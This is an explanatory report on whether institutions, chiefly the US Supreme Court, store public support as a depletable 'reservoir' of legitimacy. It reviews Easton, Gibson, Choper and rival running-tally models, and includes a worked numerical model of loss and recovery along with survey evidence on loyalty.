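# Legitimacy as a reservoir of public support: whether institutions can use it up and how fast it returns

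## What it means to say that an institution stores public support

In political science, legitimacy is the belief, among the people who live under an institution, that it has the right to make decisions and that they ought to accept them. Many researchers treat this belief as a store of goodwill that people formed earlier and that officials can rely on when they have to make an unpopular decision. Scholars have used the idea longest in the study of courts, but they have also applied it to legislatures, party systems and whole forms of government.

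Courts are the standard case because they have little besides legitimacy to rely on. The political scientist James Gibson argues in *Legitimacy Is for Losers* (2015) that legitimacy is a court's only effective political capital, because a court has no "purse" with which to reward obedience and no "sword" with which to compel it. Suppose that judges throw out an obviously guilty man's burglary conviction because the police searched a house illegally, and most people who hear of it are angry. The ruling takes effect only if prosecutors, police and legislators go along with it, and those officials will find it easier to refuse if they think voters would approve.

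Courts in many democracies exist partly to protect people's rights against the majority, which can require unpopular rulings. They could not do that for long if the public accepted only the rulings it liked. A court that doubts its standing with the public may also become timid. Gibson cites reporting that Chief Justice John Roberts changed his vote in 2012 to uphold President Obama's health insurance law because he wanted to protect the US Supreme Court's legitimacy.

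### Easton's account

The theory of stored public support comes from David Easton, a political scientist at the University of Chicago. He sketched an approach to it in *An Approach to the Analysis of Political Systems* (1957) and developed it in the book *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965).

Easton described politics as a loop. Some of people's wants become demands, or calls on the authorities to act. Parties, interest groups and shared ideas about what politics should deal with filter out many wants before they become demands, which matters because too many demands put the system under stress. The authorities turn some demands into outputs such as laws, budgets and rulings. People's reactions to these outputs create new demands and change their level of support, and both affect the next round.

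A political system takes in both demands and support. Demands give the authorities something to decide, and support gives them some expectation that people will go along with the decision. In *Theoretical Approaches to Political Support*, Easton (1976) distinguished three objects of support: the authorities (whoever holds office now), the regime (the offices themselves and the rules that govern them) and the political community (the people who share those rules). For a court, these would be the current judges, the court with its power to strike down laws, and the country. Attitudes toward one object can spread to another. Easton (1975) revised the theory in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support*, just after the Watergate scandal had driven President Nixon from office. Easton asked whether Americans were moving from distrust of a particular president to distrust of all presidents.

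Easton also distinguished two kinds of support. *Specific support* is satisfaction with what an institution or its current members have been doing. It requires people to connect their own circumstances with official decisions, which they do not always do. Easton cited Daniel Lerner's research on traditional societies, where peasants preferred to blame fate or the weather rather than a remote ruler. *Diffuse support* is lasting loyalty to an institution that does not depend on liking its latest decisions. Easton drew on research into how children learn about politics, which suggests that some of this loyalty forms early. But he did not treat diffuse support as independent of experience, and he cited evidence that adults' judgments of a regime's performance are correlated with their belief in its legitimacy.

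David Easton described diffuse support as a "reservoir of goodwill" that helps people tolerate decisions they oppose. Gibson compares it to loyalty between friends, which shows only when one lets the other down. An institution needs legitimacy only with people who dislike its decisions, which is why Gibson's chapter is titled "Legitimacy Is for Losers".

Describing public support as a reservoir assumes that drawing on support uses it up, and that what is lost stays lost until something replaces it. Loyalty could instead work like a shock absorber, which cushions thousands of blows without being refilled. Even if diffuse support helps people accept a bad ruling, accepting the ruling may not use any of it up. A fall in support also does not show that the support was cushioning anything before it fell.

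### Approval, trust, confidence, legitimacy and compliance

Everyday speech and many polls fail to distinguish between several attitudes toward a court. A shop owner who reads about the freed burglar thinks the ruling was wrong and tells a pollster that she disapproves of the way the court is doing its job. Her disapproval is low specific support. She also distrusts the judges because she suspects that they favor their own political side whenever they can get away with it. Her confidence in the court is slightly different. It is her expectation of how competently the court will do its work, and she could have confidence in the court without trusting its judges, or the reverse.

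Yet she would oppose a proposal to let the legislature overrule the court in criminal cases, because she thinks somebody independent has to decide such things and the court is the right body to do it. In that respect, she considers the court legitimate. *Performance Evaluations Are Not Legitimacy Judgments* (Gibson 2017) adopts the psychologist Tom Tyler's definition of a legitimate institution as one that people believe to be "appropriate, proper, and just", so that they defer to it from obligation rather than from fear of punishment or hope of reward.

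Compliance is behavior, and it doesn't reveal what she believes. She may leave the freed man alone because she respects the court or because she would go to jail otherwise. Easton made this point about a survey of support for the Iowa legislature, which had found that willingness to obey the law was one component of support. He argued that obedience is decent evidence of a favorable attitude when nobody is forcing people to obey. But if the legislature had passed a law that Iowans hated and widely ignored, their defiance would not have shown that they had turned against the legislature itself.

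Researchers do not agree on the vocabulary. Easton counted legitimacy as one dimension of support, alongside trust, loyalty and confidence. Researchers on courts mostly use diffuse support as their measure of legitimacy, and treat trust in the judges as separate from legitimacy or as a possible cause of it. Confusing approval with legitimacy causes the most trouble in practice. When Gallup reported that approval of the US Supreme Court had reached a new low, the political science site Good Authority pointed out that the poll had measured satisfaction with the Court's performance, which by itself is weak evidence of whether Americans still thought the Court legitimate.

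Some of Easton's early readers doubted that anyone could observe the difference between specific and diffuse support. Roger Davidson and Glenn Parker, who studied support for the US Congress in 1972, objected that the two differ in people's motives, which a researcher can hardly see. They dropped the distinction and measured support as a single quantity. Their worry is serious, because a person who is pleased with an institution will sound loyal to it whether or not she is. People like the shop owner offer a way around this problem, since satisfaction cannot explain their loyalty.

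### Four claims, and what would count against them

The reservoir theory is really a bundle of four claims, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

**Diffuse support is separate from specific support.** Some people disapprove of an institution's work but remain loyal to it. In a national survey that Gibson ran in May 2016, a quarter of the Americans who strongly disapproved of the Supreme Court's work still gave loyal answers to at least four of seven statements about its place in government. But the separation is a matter of degree. In *Supremely Polarizing*, Davis and Hitt (2026) describe Gibson and his colleagues as treating the two kinds of support as functionally independent, which they see as a departure from Easton, who expected one to feed into the other. Gibson's own wording is milder. He accepts that the two are moderately correlated, and says that loyalty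 is resistant to change rather than impervious to it. He calls the link "sticky" because when satisfaction falls, diffuse support falls by much less.

It would count against the claim that institutions store support if every change in approval produced a matching change in loyalty and hardly anyone was both loyal and dissatisfied. The opposite view, that loyalty is fully independent of approval, already looks hard to defend. *Dynamics of Political Support-Alienation* tested it on West Germans interviewed twice between 1974 and 1976, and found no support for the idea that people acquire loyalty early in life and keep it whatever the government does. More recently, *Public Approval of the Supreme Court and Its Implications for Legitimacy* (Boston and Krewson 2024) challenged the view that the US Supreme Court's legitimacy is independent of its job approval.

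Poor measurement can hide a real difference between diffuse support and approval of an institution's performance, or create a false one. In their pioneering 1960s surveys on the Supreme Court, Walter Murphy and Joseph Tanenhaus measured diffuse support by asking whether the Court carried out its duties impartially and competently. Easton noted that on a stricter classification this is a question about performance, which might explain why the answers tracked people's policy views so closely. Careless answers, by contrast, add noise to both measures, which weakens the correlation between them and makes one attitude look like two.

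**Diffuse support cushions unpopular decisions.** Researchers can test this claim only among people who object to a decision, because those who like it have nothing to tolerate. Objectors with more diffuse support should be readier to accept the decision, or at least less ready to defy it or punish the institution. If loyal and disloyal objectors respond alike, diffuse support has no cushioning effect. Loyal people may also dislike the ruling less in the first place, perhaps because they assume that the judges had good reasons, so a fair comparison needs people who object equally strongly.

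Diffuse support can be drained, though Easton thought this happened slowly. He wrote in 1975 that prolonged discontent "may gradually erode even the strongest underlying bonds of attachment". Davis and Hitt compare citizens to sports fans, who put up with many defeats but may give up on a team when losing becomes routine. They add that disappointments have to accumulate and have to fall along an existing social divide, so that the same group keeps losing and can see that it does. In the United States today, that divide is party. Gibson allows for another pattern, in which people keep their view of the court until a certain number of displeasing decisions has piled up, then revise it all at once.

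Evidence against slow erosion would be a long run of decisions that one group plainly loses, and notices losing, without becoming less loyal to the institution. A single unpopular ruling that leaves support unchanged does not count. Even after a long run, a believer in erosion can reply that it was not long enough, so no period of steady support can refute the claim unless someone says beforehand roughly how many losses, over how many years, should reduce support. If one routine ruling produced a large and lasting drop, that would confirm that support can drain but undermine the claim that it is sticky.

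**Diffuse support refills.** After a loss, support should climb back toward a baseline, the level it tends to return to when nothing disturbs it. Jeffery Mondak and Shannon Smithey proposed in 1997 that belief in democratic values restores support for courts, because once anger at a ruling fades, people go back to judging the court by their general commitment to democracy and law. The clearest evidence against refilling would be support that stays at the lower level long after the ruling has left the news.

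Support may recover even if no reservoir has refilled. People may instead keep a running tally of how well the institution has performed, and the court may since have done something they liked. Both accounts predict a rise in that case, but a simple tally does not predict that support will return without a welcome decision in between. The speed of recovery also matters because it determines how much support can be drained. A court that recovers from each unpopular ruling within months can issue one every year and lose almost nothing, but if recovery takes decades, the losses accumulate.

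### Why no single kind of study can settle the matter

The claims need different kinds of evidence because they concern different spans of time and different comparisons. A single survey can show how many people are loyal and dissatisfied at once, which bears on whether loyalty and satisfaction are separate, but it cannot show what happens to their loyalty next. A panel survey, which interviews the same people more than once, can detect a drop after a ruling, and a recovery too if the interviews go on long enough. Most panels follow one event for a short time. Experiments are better suited to testing the cushion, because researchers can randomly assign who reads about an unwelcome ruling, or which details they read, and so rule out many other explanations for differences in reaction. They are poorly suited to testing erosion. Davis and Hitt complain that scholars have read too much into experiments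 in which one disappointing decision failed to shift diffuse support, since Easton never expected one decision to do so. The natural source of evidence on slow draining and refilling is polling that repeats the same question over decades, but such polls mostly ask about approval, trust or confidence, and several things usually change at once between polls.

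## Models of how support is lost and restored

In his 1980 book *Judicial Review and the National Political Process*, the legal scholar Jesse Choper argued that the US Supreme Court has a limited stock of public support and loses some of it each time it strikes down a law or official act as unconstitutional against the majority's wishes. He concluded that the Court should save this power, called judicial review, for people who have no other protection.

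Under Choper's proposal, as Michael Les Benedict describes it in *To Secure These Rights*, the Court would have kept ruling on claims that government had violated individual rights, that a state had intruded on national powers, or that Congress or the president had tried to weaken the courts. It would have stopped hearing states' complaints that the national government had taken over their powers and stopped settling power struggles between Congress and the president. Choper thought politics already protected these parties. The states are represented in Congress, and Congress and the president have their own means of resisting each other, whereas an unpopular minority may have no allies.

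In *The Proud Pre-eminence*, a 1981 review of the book, Herbert Hovekamp wrote that Choper believed the Court "expends its capital" whenever it exercises judicial review. Overturning a popular law lowers the Court's standing with the public and the other branches of government, which makes it easier for officials to ignore its orders. Choper documented many instances of such disobedience, including Southern resistance to the desegregation orders that followed *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954.

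That record does not establish that losing esteem in a quarrel between Congress and the president weakens the Court when it later defends a religious minority, or that the loss lasts until the later case. His advice depends on both claims. Southern officials might have resisted desegregation just as fiercely if the Court had avoided every other controversy for a generation.

Hovekamp's counterexample was the *Dred Scott* decision of 1857, in which the Court denied citizenship to Black Americans and struck down a federal limit on slavery in the western territories. The Court had not struck down a federal law for fifty years, so on Choper's theory it should have had plenty of capital. Instead, the ruling met some of the longest and most violent defiance in American history. A defender of Choper could answer that no store of goodwill would have survived such a ruling. Hovekamp thought a real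 test would compare reactions to judicial review when the Court was active and when it was passive, and that Choper's evidence was too selective for this.

Saving capital also has drawbacks. Benedict pointed out that under Choper's scheme, a state could not go to court if the other states used their majority in Congress to turn it into a nuclear dumping ground. Hovekamp argued that during the Watergate scandal Americans badly needed somebody with stature and some neutrality to decide whether President Nixon could withhold information. A court that settles such a crisis may gain esteem.

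### Why a controversial court can stay popular

Mondak and Smithey's *The Dynamics of Public Support for the Supreme Court* (1997) draws four propositions from earlier research: the Court's decisions agree with public opinion more often than not; people's reactions to decisions affect how much they support the Court afterward; negative reactions have a stronger effect than positive ones; and support regenerates because people associate the Court with basic democratic values.

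The middle two propositions seem to imply that an active court should steadily lose support, even if most people like most of what it does. If the public welcomes six decisions in ten, and each welcome decision adds one point of support while each unwelcome one removes two, then ten decisions add six points and remove eight. Yet support for the Court had been high and quite stable for years. Mondak and Smithey built a dynamic model from the four propositions, estimated it, and concluded that an active and occasionally controversial Court can keep public support high and stable.

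Lost support can regenerate. Gibson (2024), in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, gives reasons why the damage from a ruling might fade. People forget the ruling, learn other things or stop hearing about it in the news, and most fall back on a loyalty they learned when young, which courtroom symbols have since reinforced. Gibson adds that people feel a psychological need for their view of an important democratic institution to be consistent with their democratic values.

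This account predicts that just after a hated ruling, people's support for the court should depend mostly on what they think of the ruling, and their democratic values should predict it less well than usual. Once the anger fades, those values should predict support strongly again. Gibson could not test the first half of the prediction for *Dobbs*, the 2022 ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion, because he knew of no survey that had measured democratic values right after the ruling.

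Democratic values may not always increase support for a court. Davis and Hitt find that Americans who believe in the rule of law in the abstract are more loyal to the Supreme Court, while those who object to recent cases of presidential overreach are less loyal. Someone who thinks the Court has let a president break the law might turn against it because she values the rule of law.

### A worked example

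A small model makes it easier to see what "using up" support could mean. It is this report's own illustration rather than Mondak and Smithey's model, and its numbers are invented. Let S be the percentage of the public that is loyal to a court at the start of a quarter. Then:

next support = S + r(B − S) − c

Here B is the baseline, r is the refill rate (the share of the gap between current support and the baseline that closes each quarter) and c is the number of points of support lost to that quarter's unpopular decisions. There is some polling evidence for a baseline. Caldeira (1986), in *Neither the Purse Nor the Sword*, found that confidence in the Supreme Court from 1966 to 1984 rose and fell above a relatively constant core of support.

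Suppose a court's baseline support B is 70, it regains a tenth of any gap below that baseline each quarter (r = 0.10), and it loses 1.5 points each quarter (c = 1.5). A court that starts at 70 has no gap to close, so it ends the first quarter at 68.5. In the second quarter it regains 0.15 points, a tenth of the gap, and loses another 1.5, which leaves it at 67.15. The recovery grows as the gap widens. At a gap of 15 points, the court regains 1.5 points a quarter, which equals its loss, so support stops falling. In general, support settles at B − c/r, which here is 55.

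Real rulings are more irregular than this. One ruling a year that lowers support by 6 points causes the same average loss, and in the long run support would swing between about 57 just before each ruling and 53 just after it. The resting level depends on the ratio of c to r, so slow recovery lowers it as much as frequent controversy does. Doubling the loss to 3 points a quarter would lower the resting level to 40, and so would halving the refill rate to 0.05.

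If a court at 70 loses 10 points at once and issues no other unpopular rulings, 90% of the loss remains after one quarter and 81% after two. The half-life is about 6.6 quarters, or twenty months, found by solving 0.9ⁿ = 0.5 for n. The court would still be missing 4.3 points after two years and 1.2 after five.

The simplest way to model Choper's capital is with a refill rate of zero. If support falls by 1.5 points a quarter, a stock of 70 points runs out in about 47 quarters, a little under twelve years. The argument that experts governing an AI emergency would draw down a finite stock of legitimacy rests on the same assumption.

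In another variant, support recovers, but the shock also lowers the baseline. For example, a ruling might lower support from 70 to 60 and the baseline from 70 to 66. Support would then climb toward 66 and never return to 70. This might happen if the ruling persuaded some people that the court was partisan, because they had been loyal to a court they believed was impartial. Davis and Hitt raise a similar concern about the Supreme Court, saying it is unclear whether its legitimacy can rebound while people believe that judicial power favors one party.

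| Version | After a single 10-point loss | With a steady cost of 1.5 points a quarter | Policy it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refill rate of 0.10, fixed baseline | Half the loss returns in 6.6 quarters, and almost all of it eventually | Support settles at 55 | Spread unpopular decisions out |
| No refill | Nothing returns | Support runs out in about 47 quarters | Save support for the most important decisions |
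| Refill rate of 0.10, shock lowers the baseline by 4 points | Only 6 of the 10 points ever return | Support settles at 51 | Avoid decisions that change what people think the institution is |

People could reasonably call support "depletable" in all three cases, but their recommendations would differ. Suppose a court has three necessary rulings to issue, each of which lowers support by 6 points. If it issues them all in one quarter, support falls from 70 to 52. If support refills and the court leaves a year between rulings, the lowest point is about 57.5. Without any refill, support ends up at 52 however the rulings are spaced, and the court can preserve support only by issuing fewer such rulings.

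A court also gains less from restraint if its support refills to a baseline. After ten years without controversy, support is almost back to that level, and another forty years add very little, so the court cannot save up extra goodwill for an emergency. That would explain why fifty quiet years did so little for the Court in 1857.

When a shock lowers the baseline, support does not fully recover with time, and the kind of unpopular ruling matters more than the number. Ten rulings that people attribute to honest legal disagreement might do less lasting harm than one they attribute to party loyalty. Repairing the damage would require raising the baseline, perhaps by changing how the court reaches its decisions or how politicians choose its judges.

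A permanent loss is hard to detect early. In the example, 6.6 quarters after the ruling, support would stand at 65 if the baseline had held and at 63 if the baseline had dropped to 66. A typical poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points, so researchers could not tell the two cases apart from a single poll. Even after five years, the difference would be only about 3.5 points.

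### Positivity bias

Mondak and Smithey explain why support recovers after it falls, while Gibson and Gregory Caldeira explain why it might hardly fall at all. In *Confirmation Politics and the Legitimacy of the U.S. Supreme Court*, Gibson and Caldeira apply the theory of positivity bias, which holds that the loyalty people already feel toward a court shapes how they see its decisions and the events around it. They had developed the theory with Lester Spence to explain public opinion after *Bush v. Gore*, the ruling that settled the 2000 presidential election.

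On this theory, people who follow a controversial case also see robes, a raised bench and lawyers who address the judge as "Your Honor". These symbols suggest that a court is different from a legislature and decides by fair procedures. When people like a decision, they give the court credit without asking how the judges reached it. When they dislike one, the symbols prompt them to ask whether the process was fair, and many conclude that it was. Their support for the court therefore falls less after a decision they dislike than it rises after one they like.

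This conflicts with Mondak and Smithey's third proposition, that negative reactions have the stronger effect. Support can still stay high under both theories, because regeneration offsets large losses and positivity bias keeps losses small. After an unpopular ruling, however, regeneration implies a drop followed by a recovery, while positivity bias implies little change from the start, or even a gain if the controversy exposes enough people to the court's symbols.

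In the conventional theory, as Gibson and Nelson present it in *Change in Institutional Support for the US Supreme Court*, the reservoir is a barrier that keeps dissatisfaction from lowering legitimacy. This description fits positivity bias better than it fits the image of a tank. Like the shock absorber mentioned earlier, a barrier need not wear down each time it works.

The protection depends on what people see when they pay attention. A televised Senate fight over a nominee lacks the symbols of a courtroom, and politicians and interest groups talk about the court as a prize. Gibson and Caldeira studied one such fight, over Samuel Alito's nomination, in their book *Citizens, Courts, and Confirmations*. Gibson has since listed politicized confirmations, scandals involving the justices, and political leaders' attacks on the Supreme Court among the events that seem to change people's loyalty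 to it.

Positivity bias would also make a court's losses depend on how much support it already has. If loyal people judge rulings more kindly, a court that has lost some of its loyal public will lose more support after its next unpopular ruling. If, in the worked example, the quarterly loss rises by 0.05 points for every point that support is below the baseline, the extra loss cancels half of the recovery. This has the same effect as cutting the refill rate from 0.10 to 0.05, and support settles at 40 instead of 55. If the loss rose by 0.10 points or more for every point below the baseline, the extra loss would cancel the whole recovery, and support would keep falling until it reached zero. A court could then look secure for many years and decline quickly once it began to lose its loyal supporters.

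### The running tally

The running-tally model, the main rival to the reservoir model, has no separate store of loyalty. People revise their tally when they hear about a new ruling, and support the court only as much as the tally warrants. Bartels and Johnston (2013) present the best-known version in *On the Ideological Foundations of Supreme Court Legitimacy in the American Public*. In it, people use a ruling to judge how liberal or conservative the Court is, compare that with their own views, and adjust their support to fit. Davis and Hitt also describe a simpler version by Logan Strother and Shana Gadarian, in which people consider only whether a ruling looks fair or political.

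Gibson and Nelson responded quickly to Bartels and Johnston's article in *Is the U.S. Supreme Court's Legitimacy Grounded in Performance Satisfaction and Ideology?* They noted that the article's experiment appeared to show that dissatisfaction with a single decision could substantially reduce the Court's legitimacy, a sharp break with earlier research. If so, diffuse support does very little to protect the Court when a ruling disappoints people.

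People also may not know enough to keep such a tally. Gibson, Pereira and Ziegler, in *Updating Supreme Court Legitimacy*, point out that the ideological model requires people to place themselves and the Court on a single scale from liberal to conservative, and to repeat the calculation after every prominent ruling. Many people could not name a recent ruling. The fair-or-political version is less vulnerable to this objection because a person can decide that the judges are just politicians after seeing one headline.

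The tally and the reservoir are harder to tell apart than the debate suggests, because they can follow the same equation. A simple tally is a weighted average of old and new impressions:

next tally = T + w(x − T)

T is the current tally, x is the rating a person gives to the court's latest performance, and w is the weight she gives to new information. This equation has the same form as the refill part of the reservoir equation, with w in place of r and x in place of B. If the court usually earns a 70 and one terrible ruling lowers the tally to 60, ordinary rulings will raise it back toward 70. With w at 0.10, the half-life will again be 6.6 quarters. Recovery would look identical in the two models on a graph of national support.

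The two models make different predictions for periods when the court does nothing that people notice. A tally should stay where it is, while diffuse support should recover as the anger fades. The models also differ on whose support recovers. Consider two people who lose every important case, only one of whom has strong democratic values. If values restore support, that person's support should recover more. If only the tally matters, both should end up with the same low opinion of the court, as long as they rate its rulings equally badly.

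Gibson does not treat the two as strict alternatives, and uses the phrase "running tally" for people's judgments of performance, or specific support. People may forget why they lowered their rating of the court but keep the lower rating, which can gradually erode their diffuse support. Gibson and the tally theorists disagree about whether anything besides the tally sustains support.

### Authority that grows with use

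In all these models, an unpopular decision reduces support or, at best, leaves it unchanged. Some scholars think it can increase support. The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely argued in 1980 that "one of the surest ways to acquire power is to assert it". Hovekamp agreed that frequent judicial review might teach people to accept it as a fact of life, and that a court that rarely used the power might provoke more outrage when it did.

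The political scientist Clifford Carrubba's 2009 model of courts in federal and international systems formalizes the idea that a court's record of use creates the support it later relies on. Such a court may begin with very little public backing. As governments comply with its rulings and the public sees the benefits, people come to expect compliance, and it becomes harder for a government to defy the court.

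Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, is the standard example outside the courts. Michael Ehrmann's *Trust in Central Banks* reports that several historians and economists argue the bank won public trust by being unpopular, because it did not give way in conflicts with the government, and that this trust then helped it stay independent. In May 1974 Helmut Schmidt, who was about to become chancellor, warned his party's leaders in a confidential report against a public fight with the Bundesbank, because "public opinion would not stand on our side". The report leaked the day after he took office.

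Schmidt's remark shows that a politician took the Bundesbank's public standing seriously enough to avoid a fight. It also suggests that the bank was unpopular mainly with the government. An institution can resist politicians without losing public support if voters take its side, so the bank's conflicts are weak evidence about what happens when an institution defies the public. Such examples are also a biased sample, because institutions that picked a fight and lost do not become famous for their authority.

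Hovekamp's own cases do not show that frequent use protects a court. The Court had used its power sparingly before *Dred Scott* and met fierce resistance. It met similar resistance in the desegregation cases, although by then it was striking down one racial classification after another. How often a court has used its power may matter less than how strongly people object to its latest ruling and whether other officials are willing to enforce it. If authority does grow with use, a successful assertion of power would raise the baseline in the equation, even if the court lost some support at first. A court that held back to preserve its support would then miss a chance to build more.

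### Whether the reservoir theory can be tested

With so many versions of the reservoir model available, a skeptic might say that no evidence could count against it. If support falls after a ruling and soon recovers, a defender can say that only specific support fell. If support stays down, the defender can say that the ruling drained the reservoir, and if it never falls, that the reservoir absorbed the effect. The equation has the same problem, because anyone who can choose the baseline B and the refill rate r after seeing the data can fit almost any path. They can explain a permanent loss with a lower B and a slow recovery with a low r.

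The best way to prevent researchers from reinterpreting a fall in diffuse support as a fall in specific support is to measure diffuse support before the ruling and ask the same questions afterward. Gibson uses six standard statements about the Supreme Court. One is that it might be better to do away with the Court if it started making many decisions that most people disagreed with. Others are proposals to limit the controversial issues it may decide, make it less independent, or remove judges who consistently go against the majority.

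Fixed questions solve the problem only if they measure legitimacy. Most of Gibson's statements concern the Court's powers or its survival, but one is that the Court "gets too mixed up in politics", which a loyal person could endorse as a complaint about the current judges. If agreement with that statement rose after a ruling while the other answers held steady, a researcher would have good reason to suspect that the measure was partly capturing specific support. It is better to check for this by examining each statement separately than to assume it whenever the total falls.

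Definitions can also reintroduce relabelling. In Gibson's study of whether rulings linger, a ruling's effect counts as "lingering" only if people's opinion of the ruling still directly affects their diffuse support after allowing for changes in specific support. That is a sensible way to study how a ruling reduces support. But a ruling could weaken people's loyalty for twenty years by lowering their view of the Court's performance, and it would not count as lingering. The total fall in diffuse support, which Gibson reports separately, is the relevant measure for whether support can run out.

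The theory also has to make predictions that could fail, and Gibson offers some, though he admits that testing every part of his model is a challenge. He expects specific support to change before diffuse support, and diffuse support to change only rarely if specific support has not. Repeated cases in which diffuse support collapsed while specific support held up would count heavily against his model. He also expects the link between the two to weaken over time but strengthen after major events. That prediction is harder to disprove, because anyone can decide afterward which events were major.

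A forecast of recovery would be a harder test. Researchers could estimate the baseline from average support in the years before a ruling and the refill rate from how support behaved after earlier rulings, then publish both before the recovery begins. With a baseline of 70 and a refill rate of 0.10 per quarter, a 10-point loss should shrink to about 6.6 points after one year and 4.3 after two, provided that the court does nothing else to anger people. If support had not recovered at all after two years, those numbers would be wrong. A defender of the model could then propose a lower baseline, but would have to specify it and wait to see whether support settled there.

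## Single surveys of loyalty to an institution and approval of its work

If diffuse support is separate from specific support, a survey should find people who dislike what a court has been doing but would leave its powers alone. To look for them, researchers need to measure loyalty and satisfaction separately. They largely agree on how to measure loyalty to the US Supreme Court, but have argued for more than a decade about how to measure satisfaction with it.

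### Six questions about the Supreme Court

In a 1992 article that Davis and Hitt quote, Gregory Caldeira and James Gibson described diffuse support as unwillingness to "make or accept fundamental changes in the functions of the institution". The loyalty questions follow this definition, so they ask whether people would weaken or abolish the Court, without naming any ruling or justice.

*Measuring Subjective Ideological Disagreement with the US Supreme Court* (Nelson and Gibson, 2020) reports the answers of about 1,530 Americans surveyed in 2014. Disagreeing with a statement counts as the loyal answer.

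| Statement, in paraphrase | Loyal | Undecided | Not loyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the Court made many decisions that most people disagreed with, it might be better to abolish it | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| The Court should have less right to decide some kinds of controversial issue | 43% | 32% | 25% |
| The Court gets too mixed up in politics | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| Justices who consistently go against the majority should lose their positions | 46% | 31% | 24% |
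| The Court should be less independent, so that it listens more to the people | 40% | 29% | 32% |
| The Court will inevitably get mixed up in politics, so there should be stronger means of controlling it | 34% | 32% | 34% |

Researchers score each answer from 1 point (strongly agree) to 5 points (strongly disagree), add up the points and rescale the total to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the shop owner who was angry about the freed burglar strongly opposes making the Court less independent (5 points). She also opposes abolishing it (4) and limiting the issues it may decide (4). She is neutral about removing justices (3), would like somewhat more control over the Court (2), and strongly agrees that it is too mixed up in politics (1). Her total is 19 on a scale from 6 to 30, so her score is (19 − 6)/(30 − 6), or 0.54. The average in the 2014 survey was 0.55.

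The share of Americans who appear loyal to the Court ranges from 20% to 60% depending on the question, so no single percentage can establish how many consider it legitimate. The score is more useful for comparing groups or years.

People who give a loyal answer to one question tend to give loyal answers to the others. Nelson and Gibson report a reliability of 0.89, where 1 would mean no random error. But agreeing with any of the six statements counts as disloyal, so a respondent who agrees with whatever an interviewer reads out will look consistently disloyal to the Court. That habit would raise the reliability figure without making the score a better measure of loyalty.

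### What loyal people have in common

In the 1992 article, Caldeira and Gibson found that people committed to individual freedom and other democratic values were more likely to support the Court. In *The Legitimacy of the U.S. Supreme Court in a Polarized Polity* (2007), Gibson examined surveys from 1987 to 2005 and found that loyalty was rooted in those values and unconnected to party or ideology. He inferred that support for the Court would change slowly because people's values change slowly.

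In April 2025 Davis and Hitt asked Americans about their general commitment to following the law, which researchers often treat as a democratic value. Commitment was higher among people with authoritarian preferences (a liking for conformity and control) and among people who felt warmly toward President Trump. The link between such commitments and loyalty to the Court may therefore partly reflect respect for authority in general, or satisfaction with the winning side.

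Knowledge of the Court gives better evidence that loyalty and satisfaction are different attitudes. In the 2014 survey, knowledge had a correlation of 0.39 with loyalty, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with ratings of the Court's performance was only 0.18, and knowledgeable people were slightly less likely to call the Court's decisions "about right". If loyalty and satisfaction were the same attitude, knowledge should have been related to both in much the same way.

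*On the Legitimacy of National High Courts* (Gibson, Caldeira and Baird 1998) compared public attitudes in eighteen countries and found that the US Supreme Court was not unique in the esteem it enjoyed. People tended to give their courts credit for decisions they liked without penalizing them for decisions they disliked. Satisfaction with a court and loyalty to it were generally more closely linked where the court was older.

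Gibson and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that an older court has had time to please one group after another. A court might please business owners in one decade, religious minorities in the next and trade unions in the one after. If each group remembers its victory and forgives its defeats, most of the country will eventually have some reason to be loyal. A new court may have pleased only one of these groups.

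The strength of the correlation between satisfaction and loyalty cannot show whether a court has built up loyalty by pleasing people or is losing it by disappointing them. Researchers usually take a weak link in American surveys as a sign of a healthy court, but in the eighteen-country study a stronger link was a sign of success, because it suggested that the court had turned satisfaction into loyalty.

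The explanation also relies on comparing courts of different ages, because the researchers could not follow any one court as it aged. Old courts tend to be in old democracies, where people have had longer to get used to every institution.

### The dispute over ideology

Bartels and Kramon (2024) divide explanations of support for judicial power into those based on process, such as whether people think the court is fair or believe in democratic values, and those based on outcomes, or whether people like what the court decides. Until 2013, most American evidence supported the process explanations.

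Much of that evidence came from comparing liberals with conservatives. Researchers assumed the Court was conservative, so they expected liberals to be less loyal if ideology mattered. Bartels and Johnston objected that people could reasonably see the Court's record as conservative, moderate or even liberal. A conservative who thinks the Court is liberal disagrees with it as much as a liberal who thinks it is conservative. If both are disloyal for that reason, liberals and conservatives will have similar average loyalty scores, and ideology will appear not to matter.

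Bartels and Johnston measured the mismatch between people's own views and their perception of the Supreme Court, and found that disagreement substantially lowered the Court's legitimacy. Johnston (2012), in *Perceptions of Supreme Court Legitimacy*, contrasted this result with the accepted view that people saw the Court as above politics and that its legitimacy did not depend on whether they liked its decisions.

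In a 2015 reanalysis, Gibson and Nelson found only a weak link between approval and loyalty, and again traced loyalty to democratic values. They had written in a 2014 review that any direct relationship between specific and diffuse support was "at best, a small one".

Part of the difference comes from how researchers measure disagreement. They can calculate the distance between where people place themselves and where they place the Court on a scale from liberal to conservative, or they can ask directly whether the Court's decisions are too liberal, too conservative or about right. Calculating a distance assumes that the scale means something to the person answering. Someone who thinks the justices decide each case on its legal merits may pick a point for the Court only because the survey asks for one.

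In their 2014 survey, Nelson and Gibson asked people how well the disagreement score that researchers had given them represented their views. Forty percent rejected their scores, and Nelson and Gibson concluded that researchers would have to re-examine whether the Court's legitimacy depends on ideological agreement.

Errors in measuring disagreement usually make its effect look smaller than it is, so this is probably not a point against Bartels and Johnston. A score that is wrong for two people in five will predict their loyalty badly even if their real disagreement matters a great deal.

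Estimates in the supplement to Nelson and Gibson's article help to check this. They compared six versions of the disagreement score, including two from Bartels and Johnston's work and two from Gibson and Nelson's. In all six, disagreement reduced loyalty more among people who thought their score was accurate, although for one version the pattern could have been due to chance. The following figures are calculated from the published coefficients, with answers about accuracy numbered from 1 (the score fits "not at all") to 4 ("extremely well"), the numbering that best matches the survey's average loyalty.

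Among people who said the score fitted extremely well, loyalty was between 0.14 and 0.34 lower at maximum disagreement than at no disagreement, depending on the version. The larger figure is more than one and a half times the standard deviation of loyalty scores (0.22). Among those who said it fitted fairly well, the largest group, loyalty was between 0.05 and 0.17 lower. Among those who said it did not fit at all, loyalty was between 0.12 and 0.23 higher at maximum disagreement in five of the six versions, and almost the same in the sixth. Only about a tenth of respondents were in this group, and a score they rejected may not measure their disagreement.

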